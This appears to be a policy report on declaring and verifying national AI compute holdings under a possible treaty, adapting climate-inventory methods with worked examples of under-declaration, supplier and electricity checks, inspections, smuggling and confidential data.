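To see how this affects a declaration, suppose that 40,000 of State A's H100s are in a data centre owned by a company from State B. The company rents a quarter of the capacity to developers in State A and the rest to customers in State B. State B has another 500,000 H100e within its borders, and no other chips are owned or used by foreign parties.

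| Rule | State A (H100e) | State B (H100e) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the chips stand | 318,000 | 500,000 | 818,000 |
| Where the owner is based | 278,000 | 540,000 | 818,000 |
| Where the customers are based | 288,000 | 530,000 | 818,000 |

The sum is correct as long as both states follow the same rule. If State A counts by location and State B by owner, they declare a total of 858,000, because both count the data centre. If they swap rules, they declare 778,000, because neither counts it. Under a ceiling, both governments would prefer this last outcome, and they could reach it without making a false declaration.

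Location is probably the best rule for the main total. A chip is in only one place on 31 December, inspectors can visit it, and the host government has legal power over the building and its electricity. A cloud provider's customers can change by the hour, and some of them are resellers whose own customers the provider may not know. Company ownership is more stable, but it can span several countries.

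The drawback is that a chip's location is weak evidence of who benefits from it. Chinese companies can generally rent foreign cloud capacity under current US export controls, and Epoch AI leaves such capacity out of its estimate of chips smuggled into China because the hardware never enters the country. A state that had reached its ceiling could likewise let its companies use more compute in a friendly neighbour's data centres.

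States could partly fix this by adding lines beside the national total, like the one inventories have for international flight fuel. State A could list the 40,000 foreign-owned chips on its territory and the share that foreign customers use, and State B could list the chips its companies own abroad. The extra lines would not change the totals, but other governments could see whether the two declarations matched.

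### Three tiers for compute

Some states will know the serial number of every accelerator in their territory, while others will know little more than how much electricity their data centres use. The IPCC designed its tiers for this kind of difference. The version for AI compute in the table is this report's own illustration.

| Tier | What the state measures | What it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Electrical power of its AI data centres | One default factor for all chips |
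| 2 | Number of chips of each model | A conversion factor for each model |
| 3 | Individual chips in service, from each facility's records | A conversion factor for each exact version |

The Tier 1 default could come from a typical H100 server, which holds eight chips and draws up to 10.2 kW, or 1.275 kW per chip. Cooling, networking and electrical losses might add 30 percent, for a total of 1.66 kW per H100e.

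Suppose that State A's servers, each with eight chips, draw up to 6.5 kW for the A100, 10.2 for the H100 and 14.3 for the B200 (the last is the maximum that NVIDIA lists for its own B200 server). With the same 30 percent on top, the sites draw about 494 MW at full load. The Tier 1 estimate is:

494,000 kW ÷ 1.66 kW per H100e = about 298,000 H100e

Tier 2 requires a count of chips by model. Each conversion factor is the chip's 16-bit speed, without sparsity, divided by 989.

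| Model | Chips | Trillion operations per second | Conversion factor | H100e from the count (Tier 2) | H100e from power (Tier 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 100,000 | 312 | 0.315 | 31,500 | 64,000 |
| H100 | 150,000 | 989 | 1 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| B200 | 60,000 | 2,250 | 2.275 | 136,500 | 84,000 |
| Total | 310,000 | | | 318,000 | 298,000 |

The two totals for State A differ by only 6 percent, mostly because two errors in the power method happen to offset each other. The method overestimates the capacity of the old A100s by a factor of two, because they use a lot of electricity for the work they do, and greatly underestimates that of the B200s.

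They wouldn't cancel everywhere. A country with the same 494 MW but only A100s would have about 148,000 H100e, and one with only B200s would have about 484,000. Tier 1 would give both 298,000. The default factor for coal is far more reliable, because the IPCC's range extends only about 5 percent above or below it.

A default can become outdated quickly, as OpenAI's figures show. The company disclosed capacity of about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that these amounted to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.7 million H100e, or roughly 1.9, 1.6 and 1.1 kW per H100e. (Epoch uses 8-bit speeds, which makes little difference for these chips.) The default of 1.66 kW per H100e would have underestimated OpenAI's compute by about 6 percent for 2024 and about a third for 2025, so the treaty body would have to update it often.

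"Power" also needs a definition. By Epoch's rule of thumb, an AI data centre draws roughly twice the combined rating of its chips. State A's chips, rated at 400, 700 and 1,000 watts each, have a combined rating of 205 MW, so the rule gives a draw of about 410 MW instead of 494. With the 1.66 default, Tier 1 then gives only 247,000 H100e. The 494 MW figure assumes that every server runs at its maximum, which rarely happens. If the rulebook allowed either measure, a government that wanted a low total would report its metered draw from a quiet month.

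Tier 1 also works only if the state can separate AI halls from ordinary servers. The OECD blueprint cites a Google study that found machine learning accounted for less than 15 percent of the company's energy use from 2019 to 2021. A compiler who treated all of Google's electricity as AI would have overstated its AI compute more than sixfold.

So Tier 1 would be useful mainly for states with small fleets and as a rough check on a better estimate. Any state with a large fleet should start at Tier 2. This is less demanding than it may sound, because operators know what they bought.

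Tier 3 accounts for any difference between the chips bought and the chips in use. Suppose one facility in State A has invoices for 20,000 B200s, but its maintenance records show 18,600 in service, 900 still in boxes and 500 that failed and went back to the supplier. Tier 2, using the invoices, gives 45,500 H100e, while Tier 3 gives 42,300 in service and about 2,000 in storage. The records would also show which version of each chip the facility has.

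New technology may make such records easier to trust. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that US policymakers increasingly favour location verification, a group of methods that help regulators find out where a chip physically is, as a way to detect smuggling. The same methods could support a Tier 3 register.

### What the uncertainty does to a threshold

State A's compilers will not know the number of chips exactly. Suppose their count is accurate to within 5 percent for the A100s, 10 percent for the H100s and 20 percent for the B200s. The newest chips are the hardest to count because they are still arriving, and some operators will report orders as deliveries.

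These margins are narrower than outsiders achieve, though they may seem generous. Most of Epoch's estimates of worldwide chip sales have a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction. A government that can compel companies to answer should be able to produce a more precise estimate.

| Model | H100e | Uncertainty of the count | Uncertainty in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 31,500 | 5% | 1,600 |
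| H100 | 150,000 | 10% | 15,000 |
| B200 | 136,500 | 20% | 27,300 |
| Total | 318,000 | 10% | 31,200 |

The total comes from the IPCC's formula for adding sources with independent errors. If the errors all shared a cause, such as a customs office that missed a tenth of everything, they would not cancel and the margin could reach 44,000.

Ranking the chip models by size doesn't help much here, because all three become key categories. The H100 and the B200 together make up 90 percent of the total, so the A100 is needed to reach the 95 percent cutoff. With so few categories, ranking by size and uncertainty is more informative. In that ranking, the B200 accounts for 62 percent of the total and the H100 for 34 percent, so the A100 drops out, although State A has far more A100s than B200s.

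The B200 is therefore the key category where better data would help most. Halving the uncertainty of State A's B200 count would reduce the margin on its total from 31,000 to about 20,000 H100e, while a perfect count of its A100s would barely change it.

Suppose that a treaty places extra duties on any state with more than 300,000 H100e. State A's best estimate is 318,000, but its range runs from 287,000 to 349,000, so State A could be on either side of the threshold. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that it is above the threshold is roughly 87 percent. That falls short of the 95 percent certainty that scientists usually ask for, and a government facing burdensome duties would point this out.

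A treaty could avoid the argument by deciding in advance that the best estimate counts, whatever its margin. That rule alone would reward a state for choosing convenient assumptions, so it would be better to combine it with a duty to improve the data. Any state whose range included a threshold would have to move its main source of uncertainty up a tier before the next declaration. State A would need facility records for its B200s. If those records cut the uncertainty of the B200 count to about 7 percent, and the best estimate stayed the same, the whole range would lie above 300,000.

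### Rules that resist gaming

State A is about 18,000 H100e over the threshold. Its government could get below it by reclassifying 8,000 B200s as spare parts, or by deciding that a research institute's cluster isn't for AI. Accountants call this creative compliance, and it is a bigger danger than arithmetic mistakes once a number has legal consequences.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposed seven principles to prevent it. The principles were written for the money and compute that a company uses to develop a model, not the chips a country holds, so they need some adapting.

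Casper and colleagues' main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. V3 learned partly from the outputs of R1, another DeepSeek model, but the figure left out the cost of training R1. They conclude that developers should count everything they spend on a project, including experiments and discarded versions. They criticise guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for allowing developers to leave much of this out.

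The equivalent is for a state to list every accelerator above the cutoff, including those in storage, in government hands or awaiting repair, and argue about exemptions afterwards. Reviewers can then question an entry such as "spare parts: 8,000 B200s", which they couldn't do if the state had left those chips out.

Casper and colleagues would also accept reasonable estimates where precise figures cannot be obtained, provided that the developer justifies each one in an itemised report that auditors can check. The IPCC asks inventory compilers for something similar, and the approach transfers to compute declarations with little change.

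They also want separate thresholds for cost and for compute, because a developer can lower one by raising the other. A treaty could set limits in both H100e and megawatts. If State A declared 8,000 running B200s as spare parts, the chips would still draw about 19 MW, which would appear on electricity bills. But a power limit alone would be inadequate, since a state could stay within it while replacing old chips with much faster ones.

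One principle that should not carry over is Casper and colleagues' exemption for work that only reduces risks to society, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities. The exemption is meant to avoid discouraging developers from such work, and it makes sense for a finished activity. But a chip that does safety research in December can train a new model in January, so there is no good way to exempt it from a count of capacity.

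### What governments measure now

The OECD concluded in 2023 that no country had sufficient data on its national AI compute capacity. Many organisations didn't know their own capacity. In a public survey for the blueprint, 27 percent of respondents said they measured their AI compute, 22 percent said they measured it irregularly, 31 percent said they didn't measure it, and the rest didn't know.

The OECD has since tried to fill part of the gap with public information. *Measuring domestic public cloud compute availability for artificial intelligence* (Lehdonvirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for finding where the big cloud companies offer AI chips to customers. According to the OECD's *The geography of AI compute*, a 2023 pilot covered six providers and found 187 cloud regions (groups of data centres) in 39 economies. Only 13 OECD countries hosted public cloud compute suitable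 for training advanced models.

This method was cheap and transparent, and anyone could repeat it, but it doesn't count chips. The OECD's current database sorts each cloud zone into one of four classes by the best chip available there, with a separate category for zones that have none. A zone with a few A100s and a zone with 100,000 of the latest chips are therefore both in the top class. Google's TPU v3 chip appears in two classes at once. The method also omits private clusters and government machines, which would matter most for a treaty. The OECD plans to add estimates of energy use and data-centre capacity, which could eventually supply the inputs for Tier 1.

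Some governments have asked operators for data directly. Since 2024, EU rules have required data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment to report their installed power and yearly energy use to a European database. These figures would help with a Tier 1 estimate, although they don't separate AI from other computing. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required companies to report the location and total computing power of clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100e at 16-bit precision. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

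Even Federal Reserve staff (2026) relied on private data, from Epoch, when they compared AI compute by country. They warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. Epoch has since published its own estimates of national shares, based mainly on customs records. It estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China.

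To produce a Tier 2 count, a government would mostly need a law requiring operators to report their chips by model. In many countries, it might not have to ask many operators. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

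## Reviewing a compute declaration step by step

Suppose State A's government decides to declare less than its full 318,000 H100e. It reports all of its A100s and H100s but only 26,000 of its 60,000 B200s. Its declared total is about 241,000 H100e, which is 24 percent too low and well below the 300,000 at which the treaty's extra duties begin.

Reviewers could handle this declaration much like an emissions inventory. Several of the checks needed resemble work that researchers and journalists already do to trace smuggled chips.

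### The completeness check

The treaty's secretariat first checks that State A has filled in every table, with figures for each chip model and each site, and separate lines for stored chips and for chips that foreign companies own. Staff also check that State A has used the official conversion factors. The declaration passes, because staff don't check at this stage whether the figures are true.

The check is still useful because it commits State A to answers that will limit the excuses it can offer later. State A enters NO ("not occurring") for stored chips and lists the 40,000 H100s on its soil that belong to a company from State B.

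### Comparing the declaration with sales and electricity

The secretariat then compares the declaration with the records of the companies that sold the chips. Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei, and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. International inspectors could spot-check these records. Scher and colleagues rate this tracking as very useful for verifying other states' clusters of 16 H100e or more. They argue that even secret government projects will probably have bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

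The calculation for each chip model resembles the reference approach for fuel:

expected stock = deliveries + home production + second-hand imports − exports − scrapped chips

Suppliers delivered 60,000 B200s to State A, which makes none itself. Unless some have left the country or broken down, State A should have 34,000 more than it declared. The figures for the A100 and H100 match. State A's own compilers thought their B200 count was accurate to within 20 percent, so late paperwork is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 57 percent.

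Public trade statistics would not be detailed enough for this check. Customs codes do not separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs, according to the trade-data website World Trade Atlas. *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, by You, Somala and Edelman, explains that Epoch AI's sales database groups shipments by chip designer and manufacturer, not by destination. A treaty would therefore have to require suppliers to report deliveries by chip model and destination.

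The other comparison uses electricity. With the server ratings and the 30 percent overhead from the Tier 1 estimate, State A's declared chips could draw at most 415 MW:

| Model | Declared chips | kW per chip, with overhead | MW at full load |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 100,000 | 1.06 | 106 |
| H100 | 150,000 | 1.66 | 249 |
| B200 | 26,000 | 2.32 | 60 |
| Total | 276,000 | | 415 |

The electricity company's meters show that the same sites draw 494 MW at their peak. The extra 79 MW would power 34,000 B200s.

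Real figures would rarely fit this neatly. If State A ran its servers at 80 percent of their maximum, its true fleet would draw only 395 MW and reviewers would see no discrepancy. The declared servers need 319 MW before overhead, so if cooling and electrical losses added 55 percent instead of 30, the declared chips would account for the full 494 MW. Reviewers have good reason to ask questions when power use is too high, but they can't conclude from a normal reading that a declaration is complete.

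State A could also falsify the meter readings, and satellite images would not be precise enough to reveal it. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examined the visible cooling equipment at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis. Estimates based on that equipment ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. That range is too wide to reveal an excess of 79 MW. The supplier records are better evidence because foreign companies hold them.

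US officials have noticed a similar mismatch at a real company. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The imports also looked too large for the data centres Megaspeed had disclosed, the technology news site Tom's Hardware reported. Singapore and the United States both began investigating. Megaspeed says it follows all applicable rules, and an Nvidia spokesperson said Nvidia had found no evidence of diversion, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carries news. The gap of about 50,000 chips was enough to start an investigation, but it didn't show where those chips were.

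### Who would sit on the team

The secretariat passes its findings to a team of experts. State A's team would need people who can identify chips, people who have run data centres, a power engineer, a trade statistician and a generalist who knows the rulebook. Seven people would probably be enough, which is how many reviewed Ireland's inventory.

Power engineers and trade statisticians work in almost every country, and some climate reviewers already have the right background. Chip experts are harder to find. The companies that make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them are concentrated in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and the Netherlands. Anyone who knows the B200 chip well has probably worked for Nvidia, a competitor or a large customer.

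Technicians who install servers can recognise a B200 without knowing how to design one, so countries with many data centres but no advanced chip plants, such as Ireland, could nominate reviewers. A team would need a chip designer mainly if it suspected that somebody had disguised or relabelled the hardware. The treaty body could keep a few such specialists on its permanent staff. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly has its own team of satellite imagery analysts.

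The climate rules on conflicts of interest mostly concern nationality, which would not be enough for reviewing compute declarations. They would allow a Brazilian engineer employed by Nvidia to join the team reviewing State A, even though State A is Nvidia's customer. An engineer from a competitor would see that customer's purchases. Individual employees can also have personal conflicts of interest, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* suggests.

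A compute treaty could require reviewers to disclose their employers and shareholdings. It could also bar anyone who has recently worked for a company that supplies or runs the sites under review, or for one of that company's competitors. These rules would shrink an already small pool of qualified reviewers. To help compensate, chip companies could train the reviewers and write the manual for identifying hardware, without joining the teams.

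State A may also worry that a reviewer from a rival state works for an intelligence agency. The treaty could let State A reject one or two proposed reviewers without giving a reason, but not so many that it could choose its own reviewers.

### What the team asks

The team begins with written questions. It tells State A about both discrepancies and asks where the 34,000 B200s are and what is using the extra 79 MW. There are several innocent explanations:

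| Explanation | Explains the missing chips? | Explains the extra power? | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The B200s are in storage | Yes | No | The warehouse's address, serial numbers and a count of the boxes |
| A dealer re-exported them | Yes | No | Export papers with serial numbers, and the other country's import records and declaration |
| A foreign company owns them, and State A counted by owner | Yes | Yes | The ownership records and the declaration of the owner's home state |
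| Smugglers took them abroad without the government's knowledge | Yes | No | Visits to the original buyers |
| The sites also house ordinary servers, or use more power for cooling | No | Yes | Equipment lists, and separate meters for servers and cooling |

Only the ownership explanation would account for both discrepancies. But State A would struggle to claim that it thought foreign-owned chips didn't count, because it has already declared 40,000 foreign-owned H100s. It would also struggle to defend the storage explanation, because it entered NO for stored chips.

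Suppose State A replies that a dealer re-exported the 34,000 B200s to State C and that ordinary servers in two halls at its largest site use the extra power. Both innocent explanations could be true, and the team has to test each one.

For the re-export claim, it asks for the export papers and checks whether State C recorded the chips' arrival. Epoch AI made a similar comparison using public trade data in September 2026. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

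Some importing countries may soon keep better records. In an interview reported by Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, so that servers would not "suddenly move to another ship". But if State C had not joined the treaty, the team might get no answer from it.

In this example, State C is a member, and it finds no trace of the chips in its customs records. State A's explanation now looks weak, but the team has not yet seen any of the missing chips.

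### What a visit could settle

The team asks to visit the largest site. State A could refuse on security grounds, but it agrees. If the missing chips are in the two halls, the reviewers should find about 4,250 servers with eight B200s each.

The reviewers can count the servers by walking along the racks, but they also need to check that the servers contain the right chips. Opening all 4,250 would take too long, so they pick 59 at random. If 5 percent of the servers were empty or held other chips, the chance that all 59 would look right would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5 percent. The reviewers also compare the serial numbers with the supplier's records. The numbers match those of the B200s that State A said had gone to State C.

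Studies of AI verification generally consider this kind of inspection practical. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if states let them in. The UN brief lists the amount and location of compute among the things that can be verified now or in the near future.

Many of the harder technical problems in these studies arise when inspectors want to know what the chips are doing, and simply counting chips avoids most of them. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three rely on security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, or sensors that measure things such as power use. States could probably get round all three until engineers make substantial progress on them. For hardware that reports on its own use, the estimates of experts consulted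 for the UN brief ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

A count is reliable only for the day of the visit. US authorities have found that smugglers sometimes removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware. Cameras at the exits or a second visit at short notice would make such removals harder.

A visit can also test claims about unfinished buildings. If State A had said that its B200s were waiting for a new data hall, the reviewers could look at the construction site and compare it with older satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' study used satellite images to check a developer's claim about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The developer announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations.

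### Sites that nobody declared

State A made a mistake by keeping its undeclared chips at a declared site. If it had put them elsewhere, the declared sites would have drawn no more than 415 MW, and a visit to any of them would have found nothing wrong. The team would still have known from the supplier records that 34,000 B200s were missing, but not where they were.

Satellites would help only if the hidden sites were large. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above 10 MW, or about 10,000 H100e, if nobody tries to hide them. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A 1 MW site can use the same type of chiller as a hospital or a hotel. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test images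 but missed all four of the smaller ones.

State A could divide its 34,000 B200s among eight buildings, each just below the limit with 4,250 chips and a draw of 9.9 MW. Training a large model across eight sites is harder than at one, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* predicts that advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one. This is one reason it recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret buildings.

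Even the 10 MW limit may be optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it rests on a single analysis, and they don't rule out that a state could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if it tried. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about satellites. In its study, it found images useful for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown data centres, because the buildings can look too generic. Baker and colleagues treat images only as a supplement to their six layers.

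They have more confidence in their other three layers, which rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, though their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Eight secret data centres would need technicians, electricians and guards, any of whom might reveal the sites.

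The climate rule against relying on data the state can't see would limit how reviewers use whistleblower tips. They could ask a question or request a visit because of a tip, but they would have to base any finding on evidence that State A could see and answer.

Reviewers under a compute treaty would also need the right to inspect sites the state has not declared, which climate reviewers don't have. Arms control experts call this a challenge inspection, and six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include it. Without that right, a team that suspected a particular building could only ask State A for access.

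*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) predicts that inspectors under an agreement would know about the large clusters, but that violators might keep small secret ones. In that case, review would limit how much compute a state could hide but would not prove that it had hidden none.

### From the draft finding to the published report

After the visit, the team sends State A a draft report. The team finds that State A left 34,000 B200s, or about 77,000 H100e, out of its declaration, and recommends that State A add them. It cites the supplier records, the meter readings and its own count.

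In the draft, the reviewers do not accuse State A of lying. The evidence shows that the figure was wrong and that the chips did not go to State C, but the government might have repeated what a dishonest data-centre operator told it. The reviewers can't easily tell whether the government lied or was misled, and guessing at motives would give State A a reason to call the whole review political.

State A replies that the two halls belong to a research institute, which it believed was exempt. The team keeps its finding, because the rulebook requires states to list even exempt accelerators. State A then sends a revised declaration of 318,000 H100e and insists that it made an honest mistake.

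The published report contains the finding, the revised total and State A's explanation. It also states that the A100 and H100 figures matched the supplier records, because other governments will wonder whether anything else was wrong. The revised total puts State A above the 300,000 threshold, so it has to accept the extra duties. The treaty's members would decide on any further penalty.

### Why compute may be easier to check than emissions

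Emissions come from millions of cars, boilers, fields and animals, and no company keeps a list of them all, whereas AI accelerators depend on a few suppliers. The industry relies on TSMC both to manufacture the chips and to do the advanced packaging that joins them to their memory. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make that memory, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

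This lets reviewers check the same number in several places. If a chip maker under-reported its sales, the purchases of memory and packaging would look too high for the sales it declared. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes such a check, comparing the components implied by its sales estimates with estimates of the industry's supply.

Outsiders have traced many chips without legal powers. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Outsiders can also estimate the capacity of individual sites. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, for example, uses satellite images, regulatory filings and other information to estimate the capacity of one Nebraska data centre at 199,000 H100e.

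The supplier check is also harder to manipulate than the reference approach, which often relies on a state's own statistics. Most countries buy their accelerators from foreign companies, whose sales records their governments can't alter.

This argument is much weaker for the United States and China. American companies design most of the leading chips, so a reviewer checking a US declaration would depend partly on companies under US law. Some of the chips never reach an open market. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, which Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. TSMC's records in Taiwan would provide an outside check on American designs, if Taiwan agreed to share them. No foreign company holds equivalent records for the chips China makes at home.

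### Smuggling, resale and domestic chips

Supplier records show who first bought a chip, but the chip may have moved since. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China in violation of US export controls. This is roughly 3 percent of the world's AI compute but a third of China's.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One starts from publicly alleged cases, totaling nearly 300,000 H100e, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. Epoch's central guess is that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, but it considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible. The other method multiplies the number of Chinese dealers by the amount each one sells. The two methods give fairly close medians of about 530,000 and 700,000, which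 is somewhat reassuring, although they share some evidence.

Smuggling would distort the supplier check in both directions. A country that chips were smuggled out of would appear to hold more than it declared, even if its declaration was honest. A country that received smuggled chips could omit them from its declaration and still match the suppliers' records. Reviewers would therefore have to compare declarations across countries, because chips missing from one country's declaration may explain a surplus in another's.

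Suppliers can also record the wrong buyer. The Wire China reports that a customer agreed to buy more than 7,000 Nvidia chips from Lenovo for around $160 million. Lenovo says the customer falsified its identity and paperwork. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, recommends checking who has the chips after a sale. Inspectors under a compute treaty could do this during their visits.

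Resale leaves some traces that reviewers could use. C4ADS found Chinese government records of universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and mainland China. These quantities are tiny, and C4ADS believes they understate the real trade, but they show that a determined team can find individual chips in public documents.

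Domestic production could eventually be a bigger problem than smuggling, because a state that makes its own chips doesn't need foreign suppliers. So far, China's output has not closed the gap with the United States. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own Ascend chips, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of the largest American site.

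For such chips, inspectors would have to count output at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that factories for frontier AI chips are too large and complex to keep secret today, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. A state would therefore struggle to hide the factory, but it could still hide part of the output unless it let inspectors inside.

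## When states keep their compute secret

State A could instead have answered the questions about its missing B200s by saying that its defence ministry runs them and that everything else about them is secret. Climate reviewers have procedures for secret data, which governments designed mainly with factories in mind.

### How inventories handle confidential data

If a country has only one aluminium smelter, competitors can use its reported emissions to estimate how much metal it made. To prevent this, the country can enter the code C ("confidential") and add the emissions to a broader category. *Reporting Guidance and Tables* (Sanz Sánchez, Bhattacharya and Mareckova, 2006), a chapter of the IPCC Guidelines, defines C this way. Readers lose some detail, but the national total should still be complete.

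Under the reporting rules in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its nineteenth session* (2014), states should give as much detail as possible, but they may merge categories to protect business and military secrets. Under the Paris Agreement, a state that does this must still tell reviewers which methods, assumptions and sources it used for the hidden parts, according to UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling*.

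Sometimes reviewers need the hidden number itself. UNFCCC's *Code of practice for the treatment of confidential information* (2003) sets out how a state can share it:

- The state sends a signed notice that the data are confidential and cites its legal basis for protecting them. The secretariat promises in writing to do so.
- The state sends the data on paper only, separately from the rest of the inventory.
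- The secretariat keeps the papers in a locked place and shows them only to authorised staff and reviewers.
- Reviewers sign an agreement that binds them even after the review ends. Nobody with a known conflict of interest may see the data.
- During a visit, the state may keep the papers and let reviewers read them under its own supervision.
- The review report contains nothing confidential.

UNFCCC's procedures for applying the code also require a dedicated filing cabinet for confidential material and a log of everyone who takes a document out. Reviewers may not make copies, and they lose access when the review week or visit ends. Desk reviewers never get access, because the secretariat can't supervise people who work at home.

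The secretariat chose paper for handling confidential data because there was so little of it. UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential data in the technical review of greenhouse gas inventories* (2003) explains that encryption was feasible but might not be worth the resources. From 2000 to 2002, only 13 Parties claimed confidentiality or merged data to hide individual figures. Most of the confidential data concerned industrial processes, and some Parties had confidential data in several areas.

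| Source of emissions | Parties with confidential data |
|---|---|
| Chemical industry, such as ammonia and nitric acid | 6 |
| Metal production | 6 |
| Use of fluorinated gases, including in chip factories | 5 |
| Mineral products, such as cement and glass | 2 |
| Leaks from solid fuels | 2 |
| Production of the refrigerant HCFC-22 | 1 |
| Fuel supply (the reference approach) | 1 |
| Fuel used as a raw material | 1 |

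States disagreed over how much control a government should have over its confidential data. In UNFCCC's *Views on the treatment of confidential data during the review activities* (2002), the United States argued that a state's claim of confidentiality should stand if the state gave a reason, at least until the Parties agreed on criteria. New Zealand and Canada wanted the secretariat to publish as much as possible, so that other Parties could assess the data behind the reviewers' conclusions. The code the Parties adopted requires a legal basis for each claim but doesn't give anybody the power to reject a claim. The secretariat had suggested that states say how long their data must stay confidential, but the code doesn't require this.

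### What the current code changes

Reviews of biennial transparency reports (BTRs) follow a newer code, in UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025).

| | 2003 code and procedures | Current code |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the data | Paper only | Mainly an encrypted electronic system |
| Desk reviewers | No access | Access through the electronic system |
| End of reviewers' access | End of the review week or visit | End of the whole review |
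| Subjects covered | Inventories | Also progress towards targets and support for other countries |
| Penalty for a reviewer who breaks the rules | Personal liability, possibly under law | Also removal from the review and a ban on future ones |
| Release of old data | No rule | After 20 years, if somebody asks and the state consents |

The secretariat must also keep a register of the confidential data it receives. Only people who need the data for their work may see it.

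Sharing is still voluntary under the current code, and the state alone decides what is confidential.

The electronic system makes reviews more convenient, but it also stores many states' confidential data in one place. The risk is small for data about nitric acid, but a UN server listing the address and size of every military AI cluster would be a target for large intelligence services. A compute treaty might therefore be safer keeping the most sensitive data on paper, in the state that owns them.

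### Why compute is harder to hide in a total

Merging works well for a smelter because its emissions are a small part of a large total, and nobody outside the industry cares much about them. But State A's missing B200s are 24 percent of its true total, and if a government runs most of a state's large clusters, secret compute could be most of the total.

Compute is also concentrated in a few companies. If a country has only two large operators, each can subtract its own chips from a published national total and learn how many the other has. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, faces the same problem. Its secretariat publishes only figures that combine at least three data points, according to UNFCCC's *Treatment of confidential information by international treaty bodies and organizations* (2002). Suppose State A had three operators, with 150,000,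 100,000 and 68,000 H100e. The largest could work out only that the other two have 168,000 between them. Many countries probably don't have three sizeable operators, so even their national totals would break this rule.

A rival would also gain more from knowing a cluster's size and location than from knowing a smelter's output. Competitors and foreign armed forces could use the size to estimate how large a model the owner could train and how quickly. An enemy could use the location to target the site with a missile or to find people to bribe. Reporting only a national total would hide the locations but not the country's capacity, since the treaty exists to collect that figure.

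States shouldn't be able to use these arguments for every data centre. Epoch AI has already estimated the capacity of a Google site in Nebraska from satellite images and public filings, so a state would have a weak case for keeping the capacity of such a site secret. It would have a stronger case for government clusters and companies' expansion plans.

### What happened to military emissions

Military emissions are the closest precedent, because governments have had a security reason to hide them since the climate treaties began.

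The IPCC Guidelines put fuel for a country's military ships, aircraft, vehicles and living quarters in a category called "non-specified". States report emissions from multilateral operations under the UN Charter separately from their national totals. According to UNFCCC, a decision the Parties drafted in 1997 places emissions from other operations in the national total of one or more of the states involved.

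In practice, states have much more freedom than this suggests. Kinney, Weir and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accounting for the Uncounted* that a state may count military flights under civilian transport and the energy use of bases under that of other buildings. It may also put civilian and military sources in the same category. It need not report emissions in international waters or airspace, and emissions from a base abroad may be reported by neither the country that runs it nor the country that hosts it.

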